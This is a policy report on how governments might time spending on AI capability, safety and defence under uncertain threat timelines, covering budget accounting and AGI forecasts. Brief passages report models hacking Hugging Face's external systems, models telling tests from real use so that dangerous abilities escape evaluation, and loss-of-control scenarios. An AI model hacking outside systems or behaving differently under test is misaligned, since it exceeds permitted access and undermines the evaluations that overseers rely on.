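# Pacing national spending on AI capability and AI safety under uncertain threat timelines

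## What pacing means and why the date of the threat matters

Pacing public spending on artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding how much a government spends each year and which purposes it pays for first. A finance ministry has to divide one budget among three purposes without knowing when the dangers it is preparing for will arrive. Capability spending makes AI systems more powerful, or gives the state more computing power to build and run them. Safety spending pays for research, testing and institutions that make those systems less likely to cause serious harm. Defence applications are AI systems that armed forces and intelligence services buy, along with the training and testing needed to field them.

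Experts disagree about the dates by decades. Many forecasts concern AGI (artificial general intelligence), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. When it was written, some heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, while the median forecast in the latest large survey of experts was 2047 for a closely related milestone.

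The date of the threat matters to a budget because preparation is slow. Suppose a country needs six years to train inspectors, build secure test sites and write the rules for using them. If the danger comes in 2034, the work must start in 2028. If it comes in 2030, the country should have started in 2024. If it comes in 2050, a programme that finishes in 2034 will be ready sixteen years early, and the ministry will have to replace most of the equipment several times in the meantime.

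### Each danger has its own date

"The AI threat" covers several dangers that may arrive at different times. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, separates the security problems that AGI might bring. Budget planners need to distinguish only four dangers: a rival's military advantage, misuse by small groups, loss of control over AI systems, and economic disruption.

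A rival's military advantage could come suddenly or slowly. Mitre's sudden case is a first cyber strike by a state whose AI finds and exploits holes in enemy networks so well that the strike decides the conflict. In the slow case, armed forces adopt AI at scale, which shifts the balance between hiding and finding, or between the precision of weapons and their quantity. The cyber strike becomes possible almost as soon as the capability exists, whereas the slow shift takes years of buying and training, and a rival's purchases give some warning of it.

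Misuse depends on what a model can do and on who can get hold of it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. The threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks has already arrived. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. The date of the threat from biological weapons is harder to determine. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices build such weapons, but it is hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still holds those novices back.

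Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant areas. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by September OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of the startup Hugging Face. This incident falls well short of loss of control, but it suggests that such a judgement can go out of date within a budget year. The date when the threat arrives could also pass unnoticed, because models have become better at telling a test from real use, and a dangerous ability may not show up in testing.

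Economic disruption follows adoption, which lags behind invention. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) expect AI to reorder national power but warn that the effect may take longer than enthusiasts claim. The experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A ministry that plans for one date should therefore probably say which danger it is planning for.

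### Being late and being early

Bengio and colleagues call the planner's problem the "evidence dilemma," in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government may entrench measures that do not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed if it waits for conclusive data.

The harms of acting too late are easy to picture. Firms or armies deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, regulators improvise, and better-prepared countries pull ahead. The harms of acting too early are more diffuse. Spending on a speculative danger takes money from present problems, and equipment wears out or becomes outdated before anyone needs it. Badly designed rules can protect large firms from small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and prevent research, a loss nobody can measure. An early build-up may also frighten a rival into one of its own, which would bring the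 danger forward. Mitre lists this among the security problems, warning that the race for AGI might trigger the conflict each side hoped to deter.

Planners compare these errors using regret, the gap between what a plan delivered and what the best plan would have delivered if the future had been known. In an invented example, protection against a danger costs $20 billion and lasts about five years, after which the state must buy it again. Without protection the danger does $100 billion of damage, and half the protection prevents half the damage. The danger will come in either year 3 or year 9.

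| Plan | Total cost if the danger comes in year 3 | Total cost if it comes in year 9 | Regret, year 3 | Regret, year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything now | $20bn | $40bn | $0bn | $20bn |
| Buy everything in year 7 | $100bn | $20bn | $80bn | $0bn |
| Buy half now, half in year 7 | $60bn | $30bn | $40bn | $10bn |

Buying now looks like the cautious choice, since its worst regret is $20 billion, compared with $80 billion for waiting. It also beats waiting on average if the chance of the early date is above 20 percent. With these numbers, the common argument that under-preparing costs more than over-preparing holds.

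The case for buying protection early depends on its price. If protection costs $60 billion, buying now beats waiting only when the early date has more than a 60 percent chance. Sarma and colleagues object more generally that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. They still advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for security measures, largely because the capacity to test AI systems costs little compared with the harm from a dangerous capability that nobody had prepared for. This advice is sound for testers and monitoring but much weaker for a large state-owned computing centre, which costs far more and becomes outdated faster.

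### Why spending evenly is a bet

Spending the same amount every year may look neutral to a ministry, but its success depends on particular assumptions about dates and returns, as any other plan's does. In the table, buying in two halves is never the single best plan, whatever the odds, although its worst case is smaller than that of waiting. It would look better if the first half of the protection prevented most of the damage.

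The assumptions about dates are easiest to see with the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant 10 percent a year, the danger has a 41 percent chance of arriving within five years and a 65 percent chance within ten. Nearly two thirds of the decade's risk then falls in the first five years, when a plan that spreads spending evenly spends only half its money. If the danger is instead certain to arrive within the decade and equally likely to arrive in each year, the hazard rate climbs from 10 percent in the first year to 100 percent in the last. "Every year is equally dangerous" can describe either case, but the two cases call for different budgets.

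*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an AI developer that does safety work with computing power taken from its customers. If the developer devotes a constant share to safety, its budget allows at most 14.77 percent, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 57.68 percent. A plan that starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and then tapers reduces the risk much more with the same budget. Early in the build-up, the firm has less computing power and weaker models, so customers lose little when it diverts a large share, and the work still protects against most of the later hazard. The percentages describe a company's computing power and shouldn't be applied to national budgets, but the reasoning for spending early applies wherever costs grow with the technology.

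*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out a case for doing safety research later. Stronger models can make the research more productive, and its findings have less time to go stale, but waiting leaves no protection against hazards that arrive earlier. Sarma and colleagues want steady support for research, talent and computing infrastructure whatever anyone believes about timelines, because research programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. A ministry may well accept this argument for its universities but not for its chip purchases.

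Splitting the budget equally between purposes raises the same difficulty. Giving a third each to capability, safety and defence makes sense only if an extra dollar does as much good in each, but the dangers they address arrive at different times.

### How AI differs from earlier armaments

Governments were the only customers for battleships and ballistic missiles, so their budgets largely determined how fast those weapons appeared. Private firms do most of the spending on AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were on track to spend more than $720 billion in 2026 on data centres and other capital projects, most of it for AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. For a comparison of size only, SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, put all US military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's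 at an estimated $336 billion. Most governments that add to capability spending will barely change how fast AI advances. Their money probably achieves more when spent on work that firms have little commercial reason to fund.

A planner also cannot assume private money will keep coming. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) carries a Reuters analysis of five large technology companies. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses generated, for the first time since 2011. If investors lose patience, a state that relied on private data centres may run short of computing power or be able to buy it cheaply.

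AI equipment also ages quickly. A warship can serve for thirty years, but the chips in a computing centre fall behind newer ones within a few years. If a $1 billion centre lost an illustrative 30 percent of its value each year, it would be worth $343 million after three years. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, also age. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score too high for the results to distinguish them. A team that can write new tests will therefore be useful to a ministry for longer than a set of tests it buys.

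Copying shortens any lead. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall such a model after release. A country that spends heavily to be first may hold its advantage only briefly, and its followers may spend far less.

How much a lead matters is disputed. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, makes the case for American restraint, arguing that a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine US security, and that nuclear deterrence keeps the country safe in the meantime. On that view, money should go to the economic base more than to the armed forces. The argument is persuasive for slow military shifts, which give a state time to respond, but less so for the sudden cyber strike that Mitre describes. The choice between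 the two views depends a good deal on how likely that strike is.

The last difference is that AI may speed up its own development, which missiles could not do. Ghaffary reported that Claude led 26 percent of research and development work at Anthropic, its developer, by September 2026, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. If this continues, hazard rates may rise steeply within one budget cycle. Sarma and colleagues conclude that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative systems appear in the late 2020s.

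### Discounting, option value and deterrence

Discounting converts future costs and benefits into today's money. At 4 percent a year, a benefit of $100 million in ten years is worth $68 million now. Uncertainty about when the threat will arrive cuts the figure further. Suppose the benefit comes from a defence that will be ready in ten years and is useless if the danger comes first. With a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the defence has a 35 percent chance of being ready in time, and its expected value today is about $24 million.

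Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a ministry can spend $100 million on a computing centre that has an even chance of being worth $160 million or nothing. Building it now loses $20 million on average. If the ministry instead pays $10 million for land, permits and a grid connection, it can wait and build only if it learns that the centre will be useful. Its average gain is then $30 million (half of $60 million), or $20 million after subtracting the $10 million. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race and keep as many long-term choices open as it can. But options take time to use, so one that requires two years of building won't help against a danger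 that gives six months' warning.

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would outweigh whatever the attacker hopes to gain. For example, a state might announce that it will answer an attack on its power grid by cutting the attacker's banks off from its own markets. The attacker has to believe that the victim will trace the attack and carry out the threat. Deterrence by denial makes success unlikely, as when a grid operator repairs flaws so fast that an intruder gains nothing worth the effort.

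Denial can fail even when a state spends heavily on it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can invest in discovery and in repair, and an attacker who attacks only when doing so is profitable. In one case, the defender invests in both and cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.5 to 0.204 units per opportunity. The attack remains profitable, so the attacker is not deterred, and it succeeds one time in three. A ministry that spreads a defence budget thinly over many systems may reduce the damage to each without deterring attacks on any of them.

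### The order of the decisions

The decisions depend on one another, so their order matters. A ministry first has to count what the country already spends. It then turns the forecasts into probabilities for each danger, and decides whether to build towards a peak year or hold a level it can sustain for decades. The United States faced this choice when President Eisenhower abandoned the target year of NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper. Next, the ministry sets a total that the economy can carry. Within that total, it decides how much to spend on safety and when, then when to buy capability, and then which defence uses to fund so that deterrence stays credible. It revises the plan last, but has to prepare for this in the first budget by naming the events that would make it change the plan and leaving some money uncommitted to respond to them.

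## Counting what a country already spends

A country's current AI spending is hard to count because it is spread across research grants, software contracts, weapons programmes and civil servants' salaries, often under other names. The first step is to sort every item by its main purpose into capability spending, safety spending or defence applications. A computing centre that the armed forces share with universities is classified by its larger use, with a note of the split.

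Many projects concern AI only in part. NITRD, the programme that coordinates US federal computing research, therefore reports "core AI" separately from AI work inside projects with another main subject. ExecutiveGov described an earlier budget request for AI research with $1.9 billion for core AI and $1.2 billion for AI work inside other projects. A planner could defend either $1.9 billion or $3.1 billion as the total, but has to use the same definition every year, or a change of definition will look like a change in spending.

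### Requests, appropriations, obligations and ceilings

Public money passes through several stages, and each produces its own figure. The government requests an amount, and the legislature grants an appropriation. An agency then signs contracts that legally commit it to pay a certain sum, called an obligation, and later makes the payments. Many contracts also have a ceiling, which is the most the agency could spend if it used every option.

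Suppose a department requests $100 million for AI software and the legislature appropriates $70 million. The department signs a five-year contract with a ceiling of $300 million, obligates $40 million in the first year and pays out $25 million of it. A newspaper could report any of these five sums as "AI spending." Obligations are usually the best baseline because they record firm commitments and appear earlier than payments. Appropriations work better for a body that spends most of its money on its own staff, because salaries do not appear in contract records.

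Contract ceilings are the most misleading measure of spending. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) analysed federal AI contracts for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The ceilings in its latest batch of contracts added up to a potential value of $4.561 billion. Of that, $4.14 billion, or 91 percent, came from 251 contracts on which agencies had obligated nothing. The ceiling was $15 million on 226 of these contracts and $30 million on the other 25. The researchers suspect that officials set the ceilings at the highest value they had authority to sign, so that they could add money later.

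### What the American contract records show

Brookings published the newest count in May 2026. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion, or less than 8 percent. The Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion of the potential value, about 99 percent, compared with $138 million for the health department and $45 million for NASA.

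The researchers searched for contracts whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI." Anyone with the records can repeat the search, but it misses contracts that mention only "machine learning" or "computer vision," as well as AI that a manufacturer builds into a missile. It also excludes secret contracts, university grants and the government's own staff. The search can also overcount, because it includes a contract's full value even if AI is a small part of the work. Some contracts may have matched because of the vendor's name, since two of the leading vendors in the first batch were AI Solutions, which held 69 contracts, and AI Signal Research.

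The search seems to miss a lot of spending. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), by the market-research firm Deltek, puts federal AI obligations at $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, or about $1.9 billion a year. The Brookings batch that falls mostly within those years contains $675 million. Deltek also found growth of only 6 percent over the period, while the Brookings figures rose by more than 150 percent between the first batch and the second. Some of the Brookings growth may reflect officials writing "AI" into contract descriptions more often.

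The two counts also differ on how much defence dominates. Deltek puts defence at 72 percent of obligations, while the other count puts it at 99 percent of potential value. The Deltek figure is older but probably the better baseline, because it measures committed money.

### Checking the growth rate

Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose 966 percent between their 2024 and 2026 batches. The rise fits a base of $675 million, since $7.2 billion is 10.7 times as much. In June, however, the same three researchers gave the base as $355 million in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), while keeping the 966 percent. From $355 million, the rise would be more than 1,900 percent. The $355 million is the potential value of the first batch, from 2022, and seems to have been used as the base by mistake. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson,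 Denford and Desouza, 2026) uses $675 million again, which confirms that base.

The June article also compares 961 contracts in 2024 with 1,743 in 2026, but 961 is the sum of the first two batches (472 and 489), while 1,743 is the third batch alone. The May report shows defence contracts growing from 657 to 1,319, but the whole second batch contained only 489 contracts, so the 657 must include older ones. The report also puts the rise in defence's potential value at 1,605 percent, when its own figures of $4.3 billion and $90.7 billion give about 2,000 percent.

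A larger difficulty is that the batches cover periods of different lengths. By the May report's dates, the third batch covers about 30 months and the second about 20. On that basis, yearly obligations rose from roughly $405 million to $2.9 billion, a sevenfold increase rather than the nearly elevenfold one in the headline. Larson and colleagues describe the second batch as covering a single year, which would make the increase about fourfold. Federal AI contracting has clearly grown fast by this measure, but a planner who projected the 966 percent increase forward would greatly overestimate future growth.

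### The 2027 defence request and what Congress granted

The contract figures look small beside the Trump administration's defence request of about $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. According to Defense Daily's *McConnell*, $1.15 trillion of this was to come through ordinary yearly appropriations and $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority.

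Much of the new technology money was in the $350 billion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drone production. The infrastructure item alone is sixteen times the yearly obligations in the Brookings data, so a ministry could learn almost nothing about present spending from a baseline that mixed requests with obligations.

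Congress did not go along with the plan. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1.1 trillion but called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated," according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Two senior Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed any reconciliation bill. In November that committee released a $1,072.7 billion bill. Nearly $69 billion of it had been in the administration's one-time request, and the committee moved that money into regular appropriations to make it predictable, according to its bill summary, *Defense, 2027*. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House* reported that Senator Coons, the top Democrat on the defence subcommittee, thought Congress was by then "out of time" for reconciliation and that the final total would probably be closer to $1 trillion.

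None of this had become law by the start of December. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reported that by November 30 the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. The government was running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11 and, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), keeps funding largely at 2026 levels. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was already preparing for another stopgap lasting until March 31.

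Congress had granted about ten weeks of funding for fiscal 2027, at close to the previous year's rate, and none of the $350 billion. A planner in December 2026 should enter the 2026 level as the baseline and keep the request in a separate column. Even the 2026 level needs care, because Congress had added roughly $150 billion for defence through reconciliation in that year's budget cycle. This shows that such a request can succeed, but the money was a one-time addition and is a poor guide to what defence will receive each year. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so Republicans will no longer be able to pass a reconciliation bill on their own.

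### Counting money once

Governments often announce the same money more than once. In July 2026 the White House promised $5 billion for AI in science, although overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. If a planner has already counted the AI work in those agencies' budgets, adding the $5 billion would count some of that money twice.

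British figures overlap in the same way. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts the AI budget of UKRI, the main public research funder, at £1.6 billion over four years, including work UKRI does for the science department, DSIT. DSIT has its own £2 billion to carry out the national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The combined total could therefore be anywhere from £2 billion, if DSIT's figure includes all of UKRI's money, to £3.6 billion, if it includes none.

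The simplest way to avoid double counting is to trace each sum to the account that pays it and record it only there. Gifts from companies should not be counted. For example, Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but these credits cost the taxpayer nothing.

### What counts as safety

The British budget of autumn 2026 shows how much the definition of safety can change the total. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million of a package of over £700 million, about 59 percent, as "AI security". The £415 million consists of £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defence.

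Only the institute's money is clearly safety spending, and it makes up about 17 percent of the package. The biosecurity lab will use AI to detect biological threats, and some of the biosecurity money will pay for medical countermeasures. Both could limit the damage from misuse without making AI models safer. A ministry would do well to record such protective spending separately, so that a new vaccine programme does not appear as a rise in AI safety research.

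The institute tests advanced models and studies how to reduce their risks. DSIT gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). The extra £120 million is hard to add to these figures because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period the money covers. Spread over four years, it would raise the yearly budget to £90 million.

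Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, though the sponsor thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so tracking its budget over time requires searching for both names.

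The centre's budget is also part of NIST's budget for AI work, so adding the two would count the centre's money twice. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives NIST's AI budget as $56 million for 2026 and the request for 2027 as $73 million. Almost all of the increase would go to the centre, bringing its budget to $27 million.

Some of the new money would fall outside a strict definition of safety. About $11 million would pay to evaluate the capabilities, weaknesses and security threats of AI systems. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, which would also promote AI that "protects free speech and American values."

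Published comparisons of the American and British budgets disagree. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which fits £60 million at around $1.33 to the pound. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's. This lower ratio may come from comparing £60 million with $10 million without converting the pounds. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff, and that in recent safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic credit it with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The difference in funding thus seems to affect results, although the American centre's position in government may matter too. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing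 its model assessments.

Public grants for outside safety researchers are smaller still. Britain's institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in 2025 that gives each project up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That would pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant. If the institute pays these grants from its main budget, adding them to that budget would count the same money twice.

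Spending by other public bodies is harder to isolate. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and it enforces the EU's AI law as well as assessing models. Japan's AI Safety Institute works inside a larger public agency. To get a figure comparable to the British one, a planner has to estimate how many staff at each body work on testing and research, and what share of computing and office costs to attribute to that work.

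### Comparing countries

China's AI spending is the hardest to count. Its published defence budget has no line for AI. If AI took 1 percent of SIPRI's $336 billion estimate for all Chinese military spending, that would be $3.4 billion, and 5 percent would be $16.8 billion. Civilian spending is no clearer, because provinces and cities support AI firms alongside the central government, often through investment funds that mix public and private money. The announced size of such a fund is usually a target, so it is more like a contract ceiling than an obligation. Larson and colleagues write that America's potential adversaries largely ignore "guardrails" in favour of research capacity, but they give no spending figures to support this, and their claim does not show that China spends nothing on safety.

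The European Commission and EU member states both fund AI. When they share the cost of a project, each may report the full amount, so adding national totals to the Commission's could overstate public spending on AI in the EU.

| Country and definition of safety | Safety spending a year | AI spending a year | Safety as share of AI spending | Safety as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, CAISI only | $10m | $2.9bn (estimate) | 0.3% (estimate) | 0.00003% |
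| United States, all NIST AI work | $56m | $2.9bn (estimate) | 1.9% (estimate) | 0.0002% |
| United Kingdom, AI Security Institute | £60m | £500m to £900m (guess) | 7% to 12% (guess) | 0.002% (estimate) |
| European Union | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| China | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Japan | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The safety budgets in the American and British rows are the firmest figures. The American AI total spreads the $7.2 billion of obligations over 30 months and has all the gaps of the keyword search. The British total is a guess that spreads the £2 billion plan evenly over four years. Its upper end adds UKRI's £1.6 billion, assuming no overlap. The total leaves out the money announced in autumn 2026. American GDP, about $33.3 trillion, is calculated from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department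 of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which puts the committee's $1,072.7 billion at 3.22 percent of GDP. British GDP is rounded to £3 trillion.

Comparing shares of AI spending makes the United States look worse than it should, because its total is mostly defence and Britain's includes none. Deltek counts about $530 million a year in American civilian contracts. CAISI's spending equals about 2 percent of that, and spending on all of NIST's AI work equals about 10 percent, which is within the British range. Shares of GDP do not depend on how AI spending is counted, and by that measure Britain spends at least ten times as much on safety as the United States, even if all of NIST's AI work counts as safety.

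## Turning forecasts into a planning assumption

Once a ministry knows what it spends, it needs to know how likely each danger is to arrive in each budget period. A forecast such as "AGI around 2040" doesn't give those probabilities, so the planner has to name one event, collect forecasts of that event only, and combine them into a probability distribution. The distribution gives the chance that the event happens within the next budget period, or within the years it takes to buy and install equipment.

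A planning assumption depends heavily on how the planner defines the event being forecast. In a 2026 review of AGI forecasting published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. People then use it widely, and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The planner should also choose an event that outsiders can verify, such as "a government tester confirms that a model can run a week-long cyber operation without human help", rather than "AI becomes dangerous".

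### The forecasts of 2026

The latest dates came from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction), which answered in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a demanding test for AGI. The system must be on commercial sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panel members forecast the year in which most of them would agree that such a system exists.

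The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. News reports tend to omit the assumption that AGI arrives this century. If a planner includes the 20 percent chance that it does not, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, with even odds by about 2057.

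Forecasters who published in November gave much earlier dates. On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping.

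Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The 2027 forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

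In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discuss an "intelligence explosion," a burst of rapid progress as AI improves AI. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that one produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

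Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted them, had shortened his own forecast two weeks earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he moved his estimate for superintelligence from "at least the better part of a decade" to 2030 at the latest, by which time AI would match the best human experts in every field. His main reason was how quickly AI had gone from failing at school mathematics to solving famous open problems. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, gave the most alarming figure, which Zvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

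### Why averaging the dates fails

The average of 2027 and 2050 is late 2038, but that date doesn't forecast anything because the two forecasts are about different events. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a capability will exist inside one company. The panel forecasts when it will agree that a product on sale has passed a hard test at a limited price.

The forecasts also rest on different conditions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published in August, states that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. A ministry has to allow for delays from new laws, agreed pauses and shortages of money. If it sees a 30 percent chance that such a delay pushes the event past a given date, a 50 percent forecast that the event happens by that date falls to 35 percent.

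Some published years are the forecasters' most likely year rather than their median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario, describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. A note added later said that 2027 had been the forecasters' single most likely year. Their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come well before the median when the possible dates stretch decades into the future.

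Several of the November forecasts share evidence. The METR report was the biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues. Patel relies on it too, and thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the essay. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolate Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is automated. A planner who treated each forecast as independent evidence would count Anthropic's data several times.

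Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. In August, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods gave almost the same date, although he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. Three months later, METR's findings implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That speedup had less than a 4 percent chance even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive.

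Averaging also hides disagreement between experts, which is a large part of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A ministry that adopts the median expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the panel's uncertainty.

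Sarma and colleagues suggest sorting forecasters by their theory of how AI will progress. Some expect that applying more computing power and data to present methods will produce AGI by the early 2030s. Others think AGI needs new methods and will arrive anywhere from the mid-2030s to after 2050. Economic sceptics accept that the capability may come soon but expect regulation, organisational habits and physical constraints to delay its effects until the 2040s or later. A planner can weight each theory, which keeps both the early and the late dates in the distribution.

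The weights depend on unsettled arguments. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* gives the main reasons to doubt that an explosion is imminent: AI still automates only short stretches of the research process, each further gain requires more money and computing power, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but weaker reasons to doubt that progress will continue at its present rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the recent pace, without any acceleration, would be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

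### What RAND found in the methods

Each forecasting method has a weakness. Surveys reach people who know the technology, but the answers depend heavily on wording, and an analysis of older predictions found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked. The panel's estimate of 2050 was 24 years away, so it could partly reflect the same habit. Prediction markets react faster. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But markets have to define AGI narrowly so that it is clear who has won, and this probably makes their dates too early.

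Another method estimates when computers will have enough power to match the human brain. In 2020, the best-known model of this kind gave a median of about 2050, and analysts who put newer data into such models get about 2030. Modest changes to the biological estimates can move the result by decades. Extending measured trends, such as the length of the tasks AI can finish, doesn't require guesses about the brain but cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

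The largest gap Sarma and colleagues find is the lack of a track record. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score the forecasters on it, and an analysis of 95 earlier predictions could not distinguish expert predictions from amateur ones. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and no outside group has systematically tried to reproduce them. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat growth in computing power, the scale of investment and forecasts' general movement towards earlier dates as robust signals, and any specific year as a weak one.

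Planners can, however, score forecasts of some smaller milestones. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a group of problems that are among the most famous in mathematics. At a constant hazard rate, that forecast implied a chance of only about 6 percent in the first year, yet AI solved one in autumn 2026.

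The panel also underestimated progress in software. In spring 2026, it forecast the length of the longest software task, measured in hours of human work, that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The expert median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours. Two cases are too few to judge the panel's accuracy, but they give a ministry some reason to move its dates earlier.

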